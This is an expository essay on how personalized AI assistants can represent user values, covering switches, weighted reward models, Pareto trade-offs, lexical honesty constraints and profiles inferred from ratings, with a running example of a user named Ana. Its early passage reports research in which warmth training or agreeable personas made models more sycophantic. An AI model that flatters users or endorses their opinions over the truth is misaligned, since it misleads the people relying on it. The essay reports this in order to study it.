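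None of the settings in the table covers a user's values, but OpenAI once planned to go further. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), it proposed letting users define their AI's values "within broad bounds", and warned that extreme customization could produce sycophantic systems that amplify what people already believe. Under OpenAI's current rules, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), hints in a conversation may shift ChatGPT's tone, but only an explicit instruction should change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

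A setting for a model's manner can still affect its honesty. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also found that such training made models more sycophantic, even though the training answers were rewritten in a warmer tone under instructions to preserve every fact. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes the cause. In its tests on school math problems, a DeepSeek-R1 model scored 82% at first, 59% after training on warm answers, and 55% after training on answers with no added tone, so warmth can't explain the loss. With Qwen3-8B, though, only the warm training lowered the score, by three points. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested personas instead of training and found that agreeable ones made many but not all models more likely to endorse a user's opinions. A developer who adds a warmth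 control therefore has to check its effect on honesty for each model.

### Counting the codes

With $k$ switches there are $2^k$ codes. Thirty switches give just over a billion, which would be enough for each of the more than 800 million users ChatGPT had when Simo wrote her essay to have a different code. Even a few codes can be useful, because on some rating tasks two groups capture much of the variation between raters.

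But few people would set 30 switches, and nobody could test all the combinations. Jang and colleagues tested each of their eight combinations on 50 requests, which took 400 answers per method. The same test with ten switches would take 51,200. Testing each pole separately isn't enough, because settings affect one another. Amazon builds its Alexa+ styles from five dimensions, such as diplomatic to blunt and reserved to enthusiastic, and says the complexity lies in how they interact. If each dimension were a two-way switch, there would be 32 combinations. Amazon offers four styles, each tuned as a whole.

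More switches also don't help with a preference that varies in strength. Let $s$ be +1 for a user who chose "concise" and −1 for one who chose "detailed". The Bradley-Terry probability that the user prefers a concise answer A to a detailed answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid s) = \sigma(s\,g)$$

where $g$ is a reward gap that all users share. Suppose one user barely prefers concise answers, with a true gap of 0.2, and another strongly prefers them, with a gap of 4. The first picks the concise answer 55% of the time and the second 98%. Both set the switch to "concise", and if they contribute equally many choices, the best shared gap is about 1.2, which predicts 77% for each of them. Averaging has returned among people at the same pole.

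### Indifferent or torn

A person who does not choose between two poles may be indifferent, because neither matters to them, or ambivalent, because both do. Survey researchers have long known that a single scale does not distinguish the two. In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the usual scale from bad to good in half, so that people rate separately how good and how bad they find something.

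An assistant should treat someone who is indifferent between care and achievement differently from someone who is torn between them. The first will accept advice that favors either value, while the second needs advice that tries to serve both, or at least acknowledges what each option would sacrifice. A binary setting requires both people to choose one value, and if they can skip the question, the system stores the same blank for both.

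### Ana's switches

Suppose Ana's assistant offers three switches: care or achievement, honest or tactful, and diplomatic or blunt. She has no good answer to the first. If she picks care, the assistant will advise her as if she had little ambition. If she picks achievement, it will advise her as if her father's illness hardly mattered. If she leaves it blank, she will seem not to care much about either.

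The same switch also can't record that Ana puts achievement first at the office and care first with her family. Simo describes a similar problem with tone, saying that most people want both directness and empathy, depending on the conversation. Alexa+ offers a crude remedy because each style applies to one device, so a user could keep Brief in the study and Sweet in the kitchen. Ana could likewise have separate switches for work and family, but her question about the job abroad involves both.

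The third switch also can't capture her taste for moderate bluntness, since it offers only the two extremes. A preset could happen to suit her. ChatGPT's Candid preset, for example, mixes blunt honesty with encouragement, but in proportions that OpenAI chose.

The switch works better for honesty. The system can treat it as a rule and reject every misleading answer before comparing the rest, instead of adding points for honesty to a total. This captures Ana's refusal to trade honesty away, and it needs only one bit.

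### More levels on the same line

Supporters can reply that a control can have more than two positions. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* wanted sliders for warmth and enthusiasm instead of three steps. More levels do help. ChatGPT's four characteristics allow 81 combinations with three steps each, compared with 16 with two, and a bluntness control with a middle step might suit Ana well. The training for Jang and colleagues' reward models ranked a neutral answer between one that fitted the preference and one that didn't, so the models learned something like a middle position, but users had no way to ask for it.

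A three-step control still places people on a single line between two poles. Suppose the line runs from care to achievement, and a person's position depends on the difference between their ratings of the two on a six-point scale. The 36 possible pairs of ratings produce only 11 differences, from −5 to 5. Six pairs have a difference of zero, so Ana, who rates both values 6, gets the same position as someone who rates both 3. A slider with a thousand positions would also put them together. In a real menu, the middle is usually also the default, so it includes people who never opened the settings.

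Distinguishing Ana from the lukewarm user requires two scales, one for care and one for achievement. ChatGPT's warmth control already works a little like this. Choosing "Less" requests a more neutral tone, not a hostile one, so the control sets the amount of warmth and leaves bluntness open. With two scales, Ana could set both values high, and the format would no longer treat the two as mutually exclusive. Whether they are is an empirical question. Such scales are already a coarse version of continuous weights.

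## Values as weights on several objectives

Ana can use two separate scales to report that care and achievement both matter to her, but her ratings don't determine which answer she should get when one serves care and another serves achievement. A weight vector adds a rule for choosing. Developers train one reward model for each named objective and combine the scores according to the user's weights.

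### The weighted sum

For a request x and an answer y, the reward models produce M scores, one per objective. The user's overall score is their weighted sum:

$$r(x,y,u) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y), \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m = 1$$

The general name for turning several scores into one is scalarization, and the weighted sum is its linear form. To train a language model for one user, developers look for the policy π, meaning the model's way of choosing answers, that has the highest average total:

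$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, J_m(\pi)$$

Here $J_m$ is the policy's average score on objective m.

The weights act as exchange rates. An assistant that stores 0.75 for care and 0.25 for achievement will give up as many as three points of achievement to gain one point of care. Switches cannot record such a rate. Anyone who can read the weights can also check or change them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) restates the guarantee that, when every weight is positive, no available alternative is better than the option with the highest weighted total on one objective without being worse on another. Options with this property make up the Pareto front.

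Weights only make sense as exchange rates between objectives if the scores share a scale. If care scores run from 4 to 6 and achievement scores from 0 to 10, equal weights give achievement five times the influence. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation before combining the rewards.

If the weights must add to 1, the problem Ana had with the slider returns, because her two 6s and a lukewarm user's two 3s both become (0.5, 0.5). A longer list of objectives helps, because Ana's weights for care and achievement will then be higher than her weight for, say, humor, while the lukewarm user's may not be. Storing the overall strength as an extra number also fixes the problem.

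### Three ways to serve many users

A model trained for one set of weights serves users with different weights badly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains that such training concentrates the model on answers that suit the training weights, so better answers for someone else become rare. The paper recommends keeping a wider range of answers and applying the user's weights afterwards. Developers who want the model itself to follow each user's weights have three options.

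Developers can train a separate model for each weight vector, which is accurate but takes a lot of compute. They can also train one expert model per objective and average the experts' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. Rewarded Soups uses this method, which is similar to the merging in Personalized Soups but uses continuous weights instead of poles. A third option is to train a single model that takes the weights as part of its prompt.

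Lee and colleagues compared the resources required on LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model. They used two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and eleven weight vectors ranging from all-helpful to all-harmless.

| Approach | What developers train | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| One run per weight vector | Eleven models | 101.94 |
| Merging (Rewarded Soups) | Two experts | 18.53 |
| One conditioned model (MAESTRO) | One model | 8.95 |

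The MAESTRO method opens each prompt with a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, it draws a weight vector, writes it into the prompt, and scores the model's answer with the same weights. Drawing mostly near-equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humor and helpfulness it left the model with a very narrow range of trade-offs. MAESTRO therefore keeps shifting its draws toward the weights on which the current model performs worst. In most of its developers' tests, it matched or beat the separately trained models.

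Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, for example, the model listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice to check local laws and get a license when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. The model needed training to respond this way. When the researchers gave the untrained model the same kind of sentence, its answers barely changed, while the trained model's answers varied over a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives it hadn't been trained on. However, reward models did all the scoring, which is a weakness across the whole field. When new reward models rescored the same answers, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but a competing method that had done well under the original ones did far worse.

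Users may also be surprised by how unevenly a slider between two objectives changes the result. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) explains that a small change in the weight can move the result far along some parts of the Pareto front, while a large change elsewhere does almost nothing. A weight of 0.5 therefore needn't land halfway between the extremes. Their method measures distance along the front and respaces the weights to make the movement more even. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) notes that with linear weights, even an infinitesimal change can switch the outcome abruptly.

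### Weights from a user's choices

Few people could say whether care should count for 0.6 or 0.7. Choosing between two answers is easier, and Shen and colleagues infer the weights from such choices. For each pair they compute the vector d of score differences between the answers, one entry per objective, and scale it so that its largest entry has size 1. They then assume

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\tau}\right)$$

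where τ, the temperature, measures how little the differences sway the user. Starting from equal expected weights, Bayes' rule produces a range of plausible weights after each batch of choices. The average of that range then sets the proportions for merging a library of expert models.

The temperature, τ, is the extra number Ana needs. Suppose one of two answers is better on care and they are equal on achievement, so d is (1, 0). With weights of (0.5, 0.5), a user with τ = 0.1 picks the better answer 99% of the time and a user with τ = 1 picks it 62% of the time. The method estimates τ but builds the model from w alone, so both users would get the same model.

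Shen and colleagues tested the method on radiology summaries, image captions and short stories, using libraries of 16 to 29 experts. Language models played the users. After 100 choices, these simulated users preferred their personalized model to an equal-weight merge in 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons on the three tasks. Gains appeared with as few as 10 choices. The inferred weights also did better than weights that a language model guessed from the user's written description, winning 59.6%, 72.0% and 58.9% of the time.

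Training a separate model for each user on the same 100 choices beat the merged model on all three tasks, especially captions, where the merged model won only 7.9% of comparisons. Simulated users also preferred models whose weights came from a plain maximum-likelihood estimate of those choices, without the Bayesian starting assumptions, although these weights varied more from one sample of choices to the next. The advantages of inferred weights are therefore mainly lower cost and readability. The only human check was by an author of the paper.

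An estimator can recover how a person trades off two values only if some of the answers they compare involve that trade-off. If every pair Ana sees differs only in length, her choices give no information about how she weighs care against achievement, however many she makes.

### The compromise that no weights select

A well-known limitation of weighted sums is that some compromises never win, whatever the weights. Suppose Ana's assistant can give three answers about the job abroad, scored from 0 to 10 on care and achievement. Answer A tells her to stay with her father and forget the job, and scores (10, 0). Answer B tells her to take the job and forget her father, and scores (0, 10). Answer C suggests asking for a later start and some remote work, which does a little for both and scores (4, 4).

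All three answers are on the Pareto front, since C scores higher than A on achievement and higher than B on care. But C never gets the highest weighted score. With weight w on care and 1 − w on achievement, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C always scores 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5.

| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (4, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A or B |
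| Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | A |
| Highest minimum score | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the geometric reason. The weights set the slope of a straight line that slides outward across the chart of scores, and the last option it touches wins. The line through A and B passes through (5, 5), and C lies inside it, in a dent in the front, so the sliding line always passes C before it reaches the last of A and B. If C had scored (6, 6), it would have been outside the line through A and B and won for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

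This matters for values because the weights that describe Ana best, (0.5, 0.5), lead to one of the two answers that leave out either care or achievement. Equal weights show that the two values matter equally to her, but not that she wants some of each.

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out a related ambiguity in training data. When two objectives have equal weights, an answer scoring 8 on one and 2 on the other has the same total as an answer scoring 5 on both, so a model trained on totals treats the lopsided answer and the balanced one as equally good examples of what the user wants.

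### Averages or single answers

Defenders of linear weights can reasonably reply that a system that flips a coin between A and B averages (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a general construction that, for any two policies, yields a third whose average scores are any chosen mixture of theirs. Mixing therefore fills in every concave part of the front, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that no policy can Pareto-dominate a mixture on the resulting surface. If only average scores matter, the weighted sum loses nothing by skipping C.

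Whether they are what counts depends on when the user's satisfaction is computed. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast two orders of calculation, where G is the vector of scores that results and u is the function that turns it into satisfaction:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\big]$$

The left-hand version averages the scores and then applies u. It suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average speed and power use. The right-hand version applies u to each outcome before averaging, which suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. The two versions give the same result when u is a weighted sum, but they can differ when u is the lower of the two scores. In that case, the coin flip is worth 5 on the left, because the lower of (5, 5) is 5, and 0 on the right, because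 the lower score of each answer it can produce is 0. Answer C is worth 4 in both versions.

Ana asks about the job once, so the right-hand version fits, and C is the best choice. For a daily news digest that alternates between items for her career and items for her family, averages are good enough. Mertens and colleagues note that single outcomes and averages can both matter in one problem. For example, a worker can be harmed by one large dose of a toxin and also by small doses that add up. An assistant's tone may work the same way, since one brutal reply can hurt even if the replies are mild on average.

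Standard RLHF already produces a mix of answers, because a language model samples its answers and training penalizes it for moving far from its starting point. Jiang and colleagues show that under this penalty, linear weights can reach the whole Pareto front of average scores if the model is flexible enough to represent any distribution of answers. Lu and colleagues object that a real network's parameters affect the scores in a highly nonlinear way, so even the front of average scores can curve inward where linear weights can't reach. The two claims are compatible because Jiang and colleagues' result applies to an ideal model, and real networks fall short of it.

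Sampling doesn't solve the problem with the single answer, however. In the formula for standard RLHF that Halpern and colleagues give, β is the strength of the push toward high scores. If a model starts out giving A, B and C equally often and the weights are equal, the trained model gives C about 16% of the time when β is 1 and practically never when β is 10.

### Rules that can pick the compromise

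The usual alternative to the weighted sum is the Tchebycheff rule. As *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) explains, it measures each option's worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point z, and the best option is the one whose worst shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{y}\ \max_{m}\ w_m\,\big(z_m - r_m(y)\big)$$

If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the worst shortfall is 5 for both A and B and 3 for C, so C is the best choice. C remains the best choice while the weight on care is between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, A or B is better.

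Evidence on training with such rules is mixed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a resource-allocation benchmark, reports that a smoothed Tchebycheff rule was the most robust when fronts had deep dents. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), switching a simulated running robot from linear weights to that rule lowered utility by 18% and hypervolume by 19%. Hypervolume is the volume of score combinations that the discovered solutions match or beat. The image-generation project *ParetoSlider* (2026) also found that the smoothed rule worked poorly with its method. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear rules with PPO, a common training algorithm for language models, and every one made training unstable and results worse.

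Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, trace the instability to conflicting training signals. Their method for robots applies the sharp rule when the objectives align and a smooth one when they conflict. It found solutions in the dents that linear weights could not reach.

Lu and colleagues keep the formula but multiply all of a training step's rewards by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is high when the latest model has extended the Pareto front. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve math problems, with accuracy, brevity and clarity as the objectives. In their best setting, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% while answers shrank from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 82.5%. Because the factor is the same for every answer in a step, it affects how fast the model learns but doesn't make C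 outscore A. A second version of their method adjusts the weights during training.

Gu and colleagues treat a preference as a direction instead of a total. They draw a ray from the best possible scores through a compromise point set by the weights, then fine-tune the model on the high-scoring answers closest to the ray. Ana's weights are equal, so her ray runs along the diagonal from (10, 10). Answer C lies on it, while A and B are about 7 points away. They report better results than five earlier methods on two tasks.

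An assistant can also avoid the training problem by writing several answers, scoring them, and choosing one with whatever rule fits the user. The rule needs no gradient and can't destabilize training, but the assistant can only choose from the answers it has written.

### A moderate amount of bluntness

The weighted sum also cannot represent a preference for a middle value, even with a single objective. If $b$ is an answer's bluntness from 0 to 10, it contributes $w\,b$ to the total. Unless $w$ is zero, this contribution is highest at one end of the scale, so no weight makes Ana's preferred 5 score above every other level.

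An ideal-point model gives a user a preferred amount and lets the score fall with distance from it:

$$r(x,y,u) = -\sum_{m} \big(\phi_m(x,y) - a_{u,m}\big)^2$$

Here $\phi_m$ is how much of quality m the answer has, and $a_{u,m}$ is how much user u wants. If Ana's bluntness target is 5, an answer at 5 scores 0, one at 3 or 7 scores −4, and one at either extreme scores −25. The unfolding maps of values use the same idea. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political science and psychometrics have long used such models.

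A weighted sum can represent Ana's preference if the designer adds squared bluntness to the list of objectives and allows its weight to be negative. Expanding $-(b - a)^2$ gives $-b^2 + 2ab - a^2$. The last term is the same for every answer, so it never affects a choice, and the other two are a weighted sum of $b$ and $b^2$. Mertens and colleagues describe the same method for nonlinear preferences in general. The weighted model is therefore limited by its list of objectives, and someone has to notice that bluntness needs a squared term.

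An ideal-point model can also reproduce "more is better" by placing the target at the top of the scale. If Ana's targets for care and achievement are both 10, answers A and B are each 10 points away and C is about 8.5 away, so the model picks C, the compromise, without any special rule.

*PAL* (2024) brings ideal points into reward modeling by treating the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula as the difference between two answers' distances from the user's ideal point, in a space with learned, unnamed coordinates. However, when Ryan and colleagues implemented PAL for their comparison, they scored answers by their dot product with the ideal point. A dot product is a weighted sum, so it again rewards more or less of any one coordinate without limit. It ranks answers the same way as distance only if all the answer vectors have equal length.

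*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matches answers to a target profile of named attributes, such as high helpfulness and medium verbosity. A language model scores each candidate answer on every attribute, after reading five similar examples, and the system picks the answer whose scores are closest to the target. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with two answers per request and human ratings of five attributes, the system chose the closer answer 59.0% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model and 68.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the larger model was right 57.2% of the time when it was given the target in its prompt and chose directly. On a second dataset, which covers six moral attributes such as care and loyalty, the system's accuracy stayed near 59% even with the larger model.

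Ordinary reward models did about as well as guessing across all the targets. They tended to favor answers that were high on every attribute, as expected of scores that only reward more of each. The matching method is limited, but in a different way, because it treats every attribute as equally important. Ana would accept an overly gentle reply much more readily than a misleading one, so her profile needs a weight for each target. Adams and colleagues leave uneven weights to future work.

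### Values that may not be traded

Weights let a gain in one value make up for a loss in another, but Ana refuses to trade honesty. If honesty has a weight of 0.9 and everything else 0.1, an answer that loses one point of honesty but gains ten points elsewhere still wins. A higher weight on honesty increases the gain needed to outweigh a lie, but it doesn't rule lying out.

Under lexical priority, the system compares answers on honesty first and uses the other objectives only to break ties, so no gain on those objectives can make up for a loss of honesty. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. *ASTOR* (2026), a benchmark for turning written requirements into optimization problems, illustrates the difference with a nurse's roster. With weights of 3 and 1 for two kinds of request, the solver drops her Thursday request, because meeting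 it would add eight hours and remove only one penalty point. With lexical priority, the solver keeps the request, because requests rank above any saving in hours.

In some settings, a very large weight has the same effect as lexical order. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) cites the well-known result that a large enough constant achieves this in linear programs. If honesty is scored in whole points and all the other objectives together range from 0 to 10, then 11 × honesty plus the rest is enough, because each point of honesty adds 11 and the other objectives can add at most 10.

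The trick fails when both quantities vary continuously. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function can then represent lexical order. Suppose there were such a function U. For each level of honesty, compare two answers at that level, one with helpfulness 0 and one with helpfulness 1. The more helpful answer must have the higher U, so the two values of U enclose an interval. Intervals for different levels of honesty can't overlap, because any answer with more honesty outranks any answer with less. Each interval contains a fraction, so each level of honesty would have a different fraction. But a continuous scale has uncountably many levels and there are only countably many fractions, so U cannot exist.

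Computers store numbers in finite steps, so the theorem doesn't stop anyone from building a lexical rule. Noise is a bigger obstacle. Reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same honesty score, and a strict lexical rule would let a meaningless difference of 0.001 decide everything. A constraint is more practical:

$$\max_{y}\ \sum_{m} w_m\, r_m(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\text{honesty}}(x,y) \ge c$$

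This is the honesty switch with an explicit threshold c and a set of weights for the answers that pass it. An answer just below the threshold counts as worthless even though one just above it is acceptable, so a designer has to decide where honesty becomes nonnegotiable. *SPA* (2025) instead applies strict priority during training, putting harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, and approximates lexical order through its choice of preference pairs.

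People's refusals to trade one value for another may be less absolute than they say. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term taboo trade-off for an exchange between a sacred value, such as a life, and an ordinary one, such as money. In a 2000 experiment by Tetlock and his colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a sick boy or on other hospital needs. They judged him more harshly if he thought about it for a long time, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between saving two boys, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they judged him more favorably if he took a long time. Tetlock also found that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it, for example by pointing out that the money would save other lives.

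An assistant could therefore offend Ana by announcing how much honesty it gave up for a better outcome, even when it picks the answer she wants. When she said "never", she may also have been thinking of lying for gain, such as to get the job. Choosing between honesty and kindness to her dying father would be a conflict between two serious values, and a designer should ask whether she meant her rule to cover that before hard-coding it.

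### Options that resist ranking

Any single score, linear or not, rates one option as better than, worse than or exactly equal to another. Some philosophers think there is a further possibility, which Ruth Chang defends with the small-improvement argument. Suppose Ana prefers neither the job abroad nor staying with her father, and the employer then adds a small bonus. If the two options had been exactly equal, the improved job would now be better than staying. But Ana may feel no closer to a decision, and if so, the options weren't equal in the first place. Chang concludes that such options are still comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par, while others call them incomparable.

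In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) turn this into a critique of reward modeling. Using a utility function means assuming that a person can always weigh their values against each other. This leaves no room for preferential gaps, where a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't consider them equally good. They cite experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps. In one of their examples, which is close to Ana's case, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure life without political freedom.

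The data make this worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that annotators usually have to pick one of two answers, so their choices never record that the two were incomparable. If Ana picks arbitrarily, a method that infers weights will treat her pick as evidence of what she values.

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a Pareto front doesn't identify hard choices. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake can both be on the front, since each is better on some objective, but choosing between them isn't hard. The front can also include two options between which a person is indifferent.

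Supporters of weights can answer that Ana doesn't know yet which option is better for her, and that more reflection or information would produce a ranking. Wang calls this a minority position among philosophers and thinks the choice could remain hard even if a person knew exactly how each option would turn out. A more practical answer is that a system has to act even when the choice is hard. Wang accepts this for self-driving cars, which can't hand every hard choice back to the driver. An assistant that only advises has less need to choose, and it can tell Ana that the choice is hard and explain what she would give up with each option.

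Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still weigh values against each other, but would not treat this as automatic. In their model of human decisions, a person evaluates the options on each value separately, puts the values on a common scale where the context allows it, and then decides. The second step may leave some pairs of options unranked. They suggest storing vectors of scores or intervals instead of single numbers, so that a system can flag these pairs. They also want AI systems to follow norms that fit their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of a user's preferences. Wang replies that these norms can also conflict and produce hard choices.

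Wang's proposal stays closest to weights. The system stores several weight vectors for a user, each a reasonable way to balance their values, and reports a preference only when all of them agree. Suppose Ana's reasonable weights on achievement run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on care. The job scores 9 on achievement and 2 on care, and staying scores 2 and 9. At 0.4 staying wins by 6.2 to 4.8, and at 0.6 the job wins by the same margin, so the system reports a hard choice. A bonus that raises the job's achievement score to 9.5 changes neither result, as in the small-improvement argument. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it.

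The range of weights that Shen and colleagues infer reflects uncertainty about the user, so it should narrow as the user makes more choices. Ana's range may look similar, but it wouldn't narrow, because her own values leave the balance open. To tell the two apart, a system would have to let her say that she can't rank the options, and record that answer separately from "equally good" and "not sure".

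## Values as a written profile

A written profile describes Ana's values in ordinary sentences, and the assistant reads it along with each request. The custom instructions that many people already write for chatbots are a basic version. Ana can write "I can't rank these two" in her profile, whereas a weight vector has no place for that unless a designer adds one.

### What sentences can hold

Free text suits values that depend on circumstances. "My career comes first at work, except when my father needs me" combines a priority, a condition and an exception. Weights could represent the same thing only if a designer had listed the circumstances in advance and stored separate weights for each. Text can also include reasons, which help a model with cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose Ana writes that she wants honesty because a doctor once hid bad news from her family. A capable model can infer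 that leaving out a serious risk would bother her as much as a false statement would, which it couldn't infer from a high weight on honesty alone.

People can also read and correct their profiles. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a study of written profiles for recommending films and travel, describes removing a wrongly inferred preference and adding a new constraint. Such edits are useful only if they last, so the recommender system in *CLEAR* (2026) gives a user's edits precedence over its inferences.

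Text also moves easily between systems, because any language model can read it. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a learned vector is meaningless outside the model that produced it, so every new service has to learn a person's preferences from scratch. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) infers a summary once per user and reuses it with different models, including commercial ones whose parameters are inaccessible. The summaries also cut the text about the user that a model has to read by up to a factor of ten.

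### Writing a profile from a person's ratings

Many users will never write a profile, so a system may have to infer one. Sorensen and colleagues do this with two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes some of a person's ratings, such as which comments they found hateful, and lists values or beliefs that might explain them. Its prompt allows it to speculate as long as the list is exhaustive. The decoder takes this profile and a new question and predicts the person's answer. It isn't given the original ratings, so the profile is its only information about the person. The researchers trained only the decoder and left the encoder as an ordinary prompted model, partly to keep the profiles readable.

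They measured how much a profile helps by the drop in the decoder's prediction loss. For a rater r with rating y on question x, and a description g(r) of that rater, the usable information is

$$I(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\varnothing}(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{g}(y \mid x, g(r))\big]$$

The first decoder, $p_{\varnothing}$, is trained to predict ratings without any information about the rater, and the second, $p_g$, with the description. Both are then tested on raters who weren't in the training data. On OpinionQA, a US political survey, the loss was 0.987 without information and 0.870 with a profile, a reduction of 0.117 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This means the typical probability assigned to the true answer rose from 37% to 42%.

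The same measure works for any description, including demographic labels or raw ratings given as examples. The table shows the results for profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column is the profile's information divided by that of the examples.

| Dataset | Ratings | Demographics (nats) | Profile (nats) | Examples (nats) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US political opinions) | 731,000 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
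| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | 199,000 | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| DICES (toxicity of conversations) | 65,000 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| Hate speech | 37,000 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| PRISM (chatbot answers) | 8,000 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |
| Habermas (UK political opinions) | 3,100 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |

Examples usually help the decoder most, followed by profiles and then demographics. On the four large datasets, profiles kept over 70% of the information in the examples. On PRISM the figure was 220%, even though the encoder wrote each profile from the same examples. A profile can't add information to those examples, but it can make their information easier for a particular decoder to use. That could explain the PRISM figure, but noise is more likely because the dataset is small and all the gains on it are tiny.

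The 70% is a share of a modest total. On the three large datasets with human raters, a profile removed only 10% to 12% of the decoder's loss, and accuracy rose by four to eight percentage points. A profile helped about as much as eight raw ratings on OpinionQA, and as much as between four and eight on DICES and hate speech. ValuePrism's 94% is a special case because each of its 4,500 "raters" is a single value, right or duty, which is much easier to put into words than a whole person.

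A profile's usefulness also depends on the model that writes it. When the smaller Gemma 2 models wrote the DICES profiles, the decoder did worse than it did with no information.

### Demographics and the political exception

Eighteen demographic variables together added 0.003 nats on hate speech, a twentieth of what a profile added. On OpinionQA, the one dataset where demographics beat profiles, political ideology alone added 0.091 nats, while sex, race, education and income each added at most 0.004. People who call themselves conservative are already summarizing their political values, so this exception only weakly supports substituting demographics for values. Demographics and profiles together added 0.158 nats, as much as the examples did.

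Other work found demographics more useful. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on social behavior from what they had said about themselves. Demographic statements helped more than any other kind of self-disclosure, but five of the user's comments on similar matters helped even more. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) predicted how individuals interpret values in text and found that combining several kinds of information about a person worked better than using more of one kind.

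### How many kinds of people there are

If people differ in only a few ways, a system could keep a short list of profiles and assign each person to the nearest one. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by sampling 100 profiles and having the decoder predict answers to every question under each one. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each rater was assigned the best-fitting one. The table shows how much of the examples' information the chosen profiles preserved.

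| Dataset | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | Own profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

The paper's text gives 51% for two groups on OpinionQA, but its detailed results work out to 56%. Either way, two groups kept more than half the information on two datasets and none on the others.

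If people were spread in a bell curve along a single line, the best two groups would preserve 64% of the variance, the best four 88% and the best eight 97%. The DICES figures are very close to this pattern, although variance and prediction loss aren't the same thing. Its two profiles also describe opposite ends of a line, from high tolerance for offensive language to strong reactions against it. The OpinionQA figures start almost as high but rise more slowly, as they would with one dominant dimension and several smaller ones. The groups along the dominant dimension largely separate liberals from conservatives, although the encoder's input didn't include anyone's ideology.

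If raters differed along ten equally important and independent dimensions, two groups would preserve only about 6% of the variance. The low figures for hate speech and ValuePrism could therefore mean that raters differ in many ways. But Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, cautions that the search may have missed the best groups. The jump from −5% to 37% on hate speech supports the second explanation, since a good first split normally captures more variance than later ones.

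The number of dimensions needed to describe people's values also depends on what they are asked. DICES raters were asked only about toxicity, so it's unsurprising that one line from tolerant to sensitive describes them well. A single slider for tolerance could work fairly well for a content filter, but it wouldn't be enough for Ana, because ratings of toxic conversations wouldn't show how she weighs a career against a sick father.

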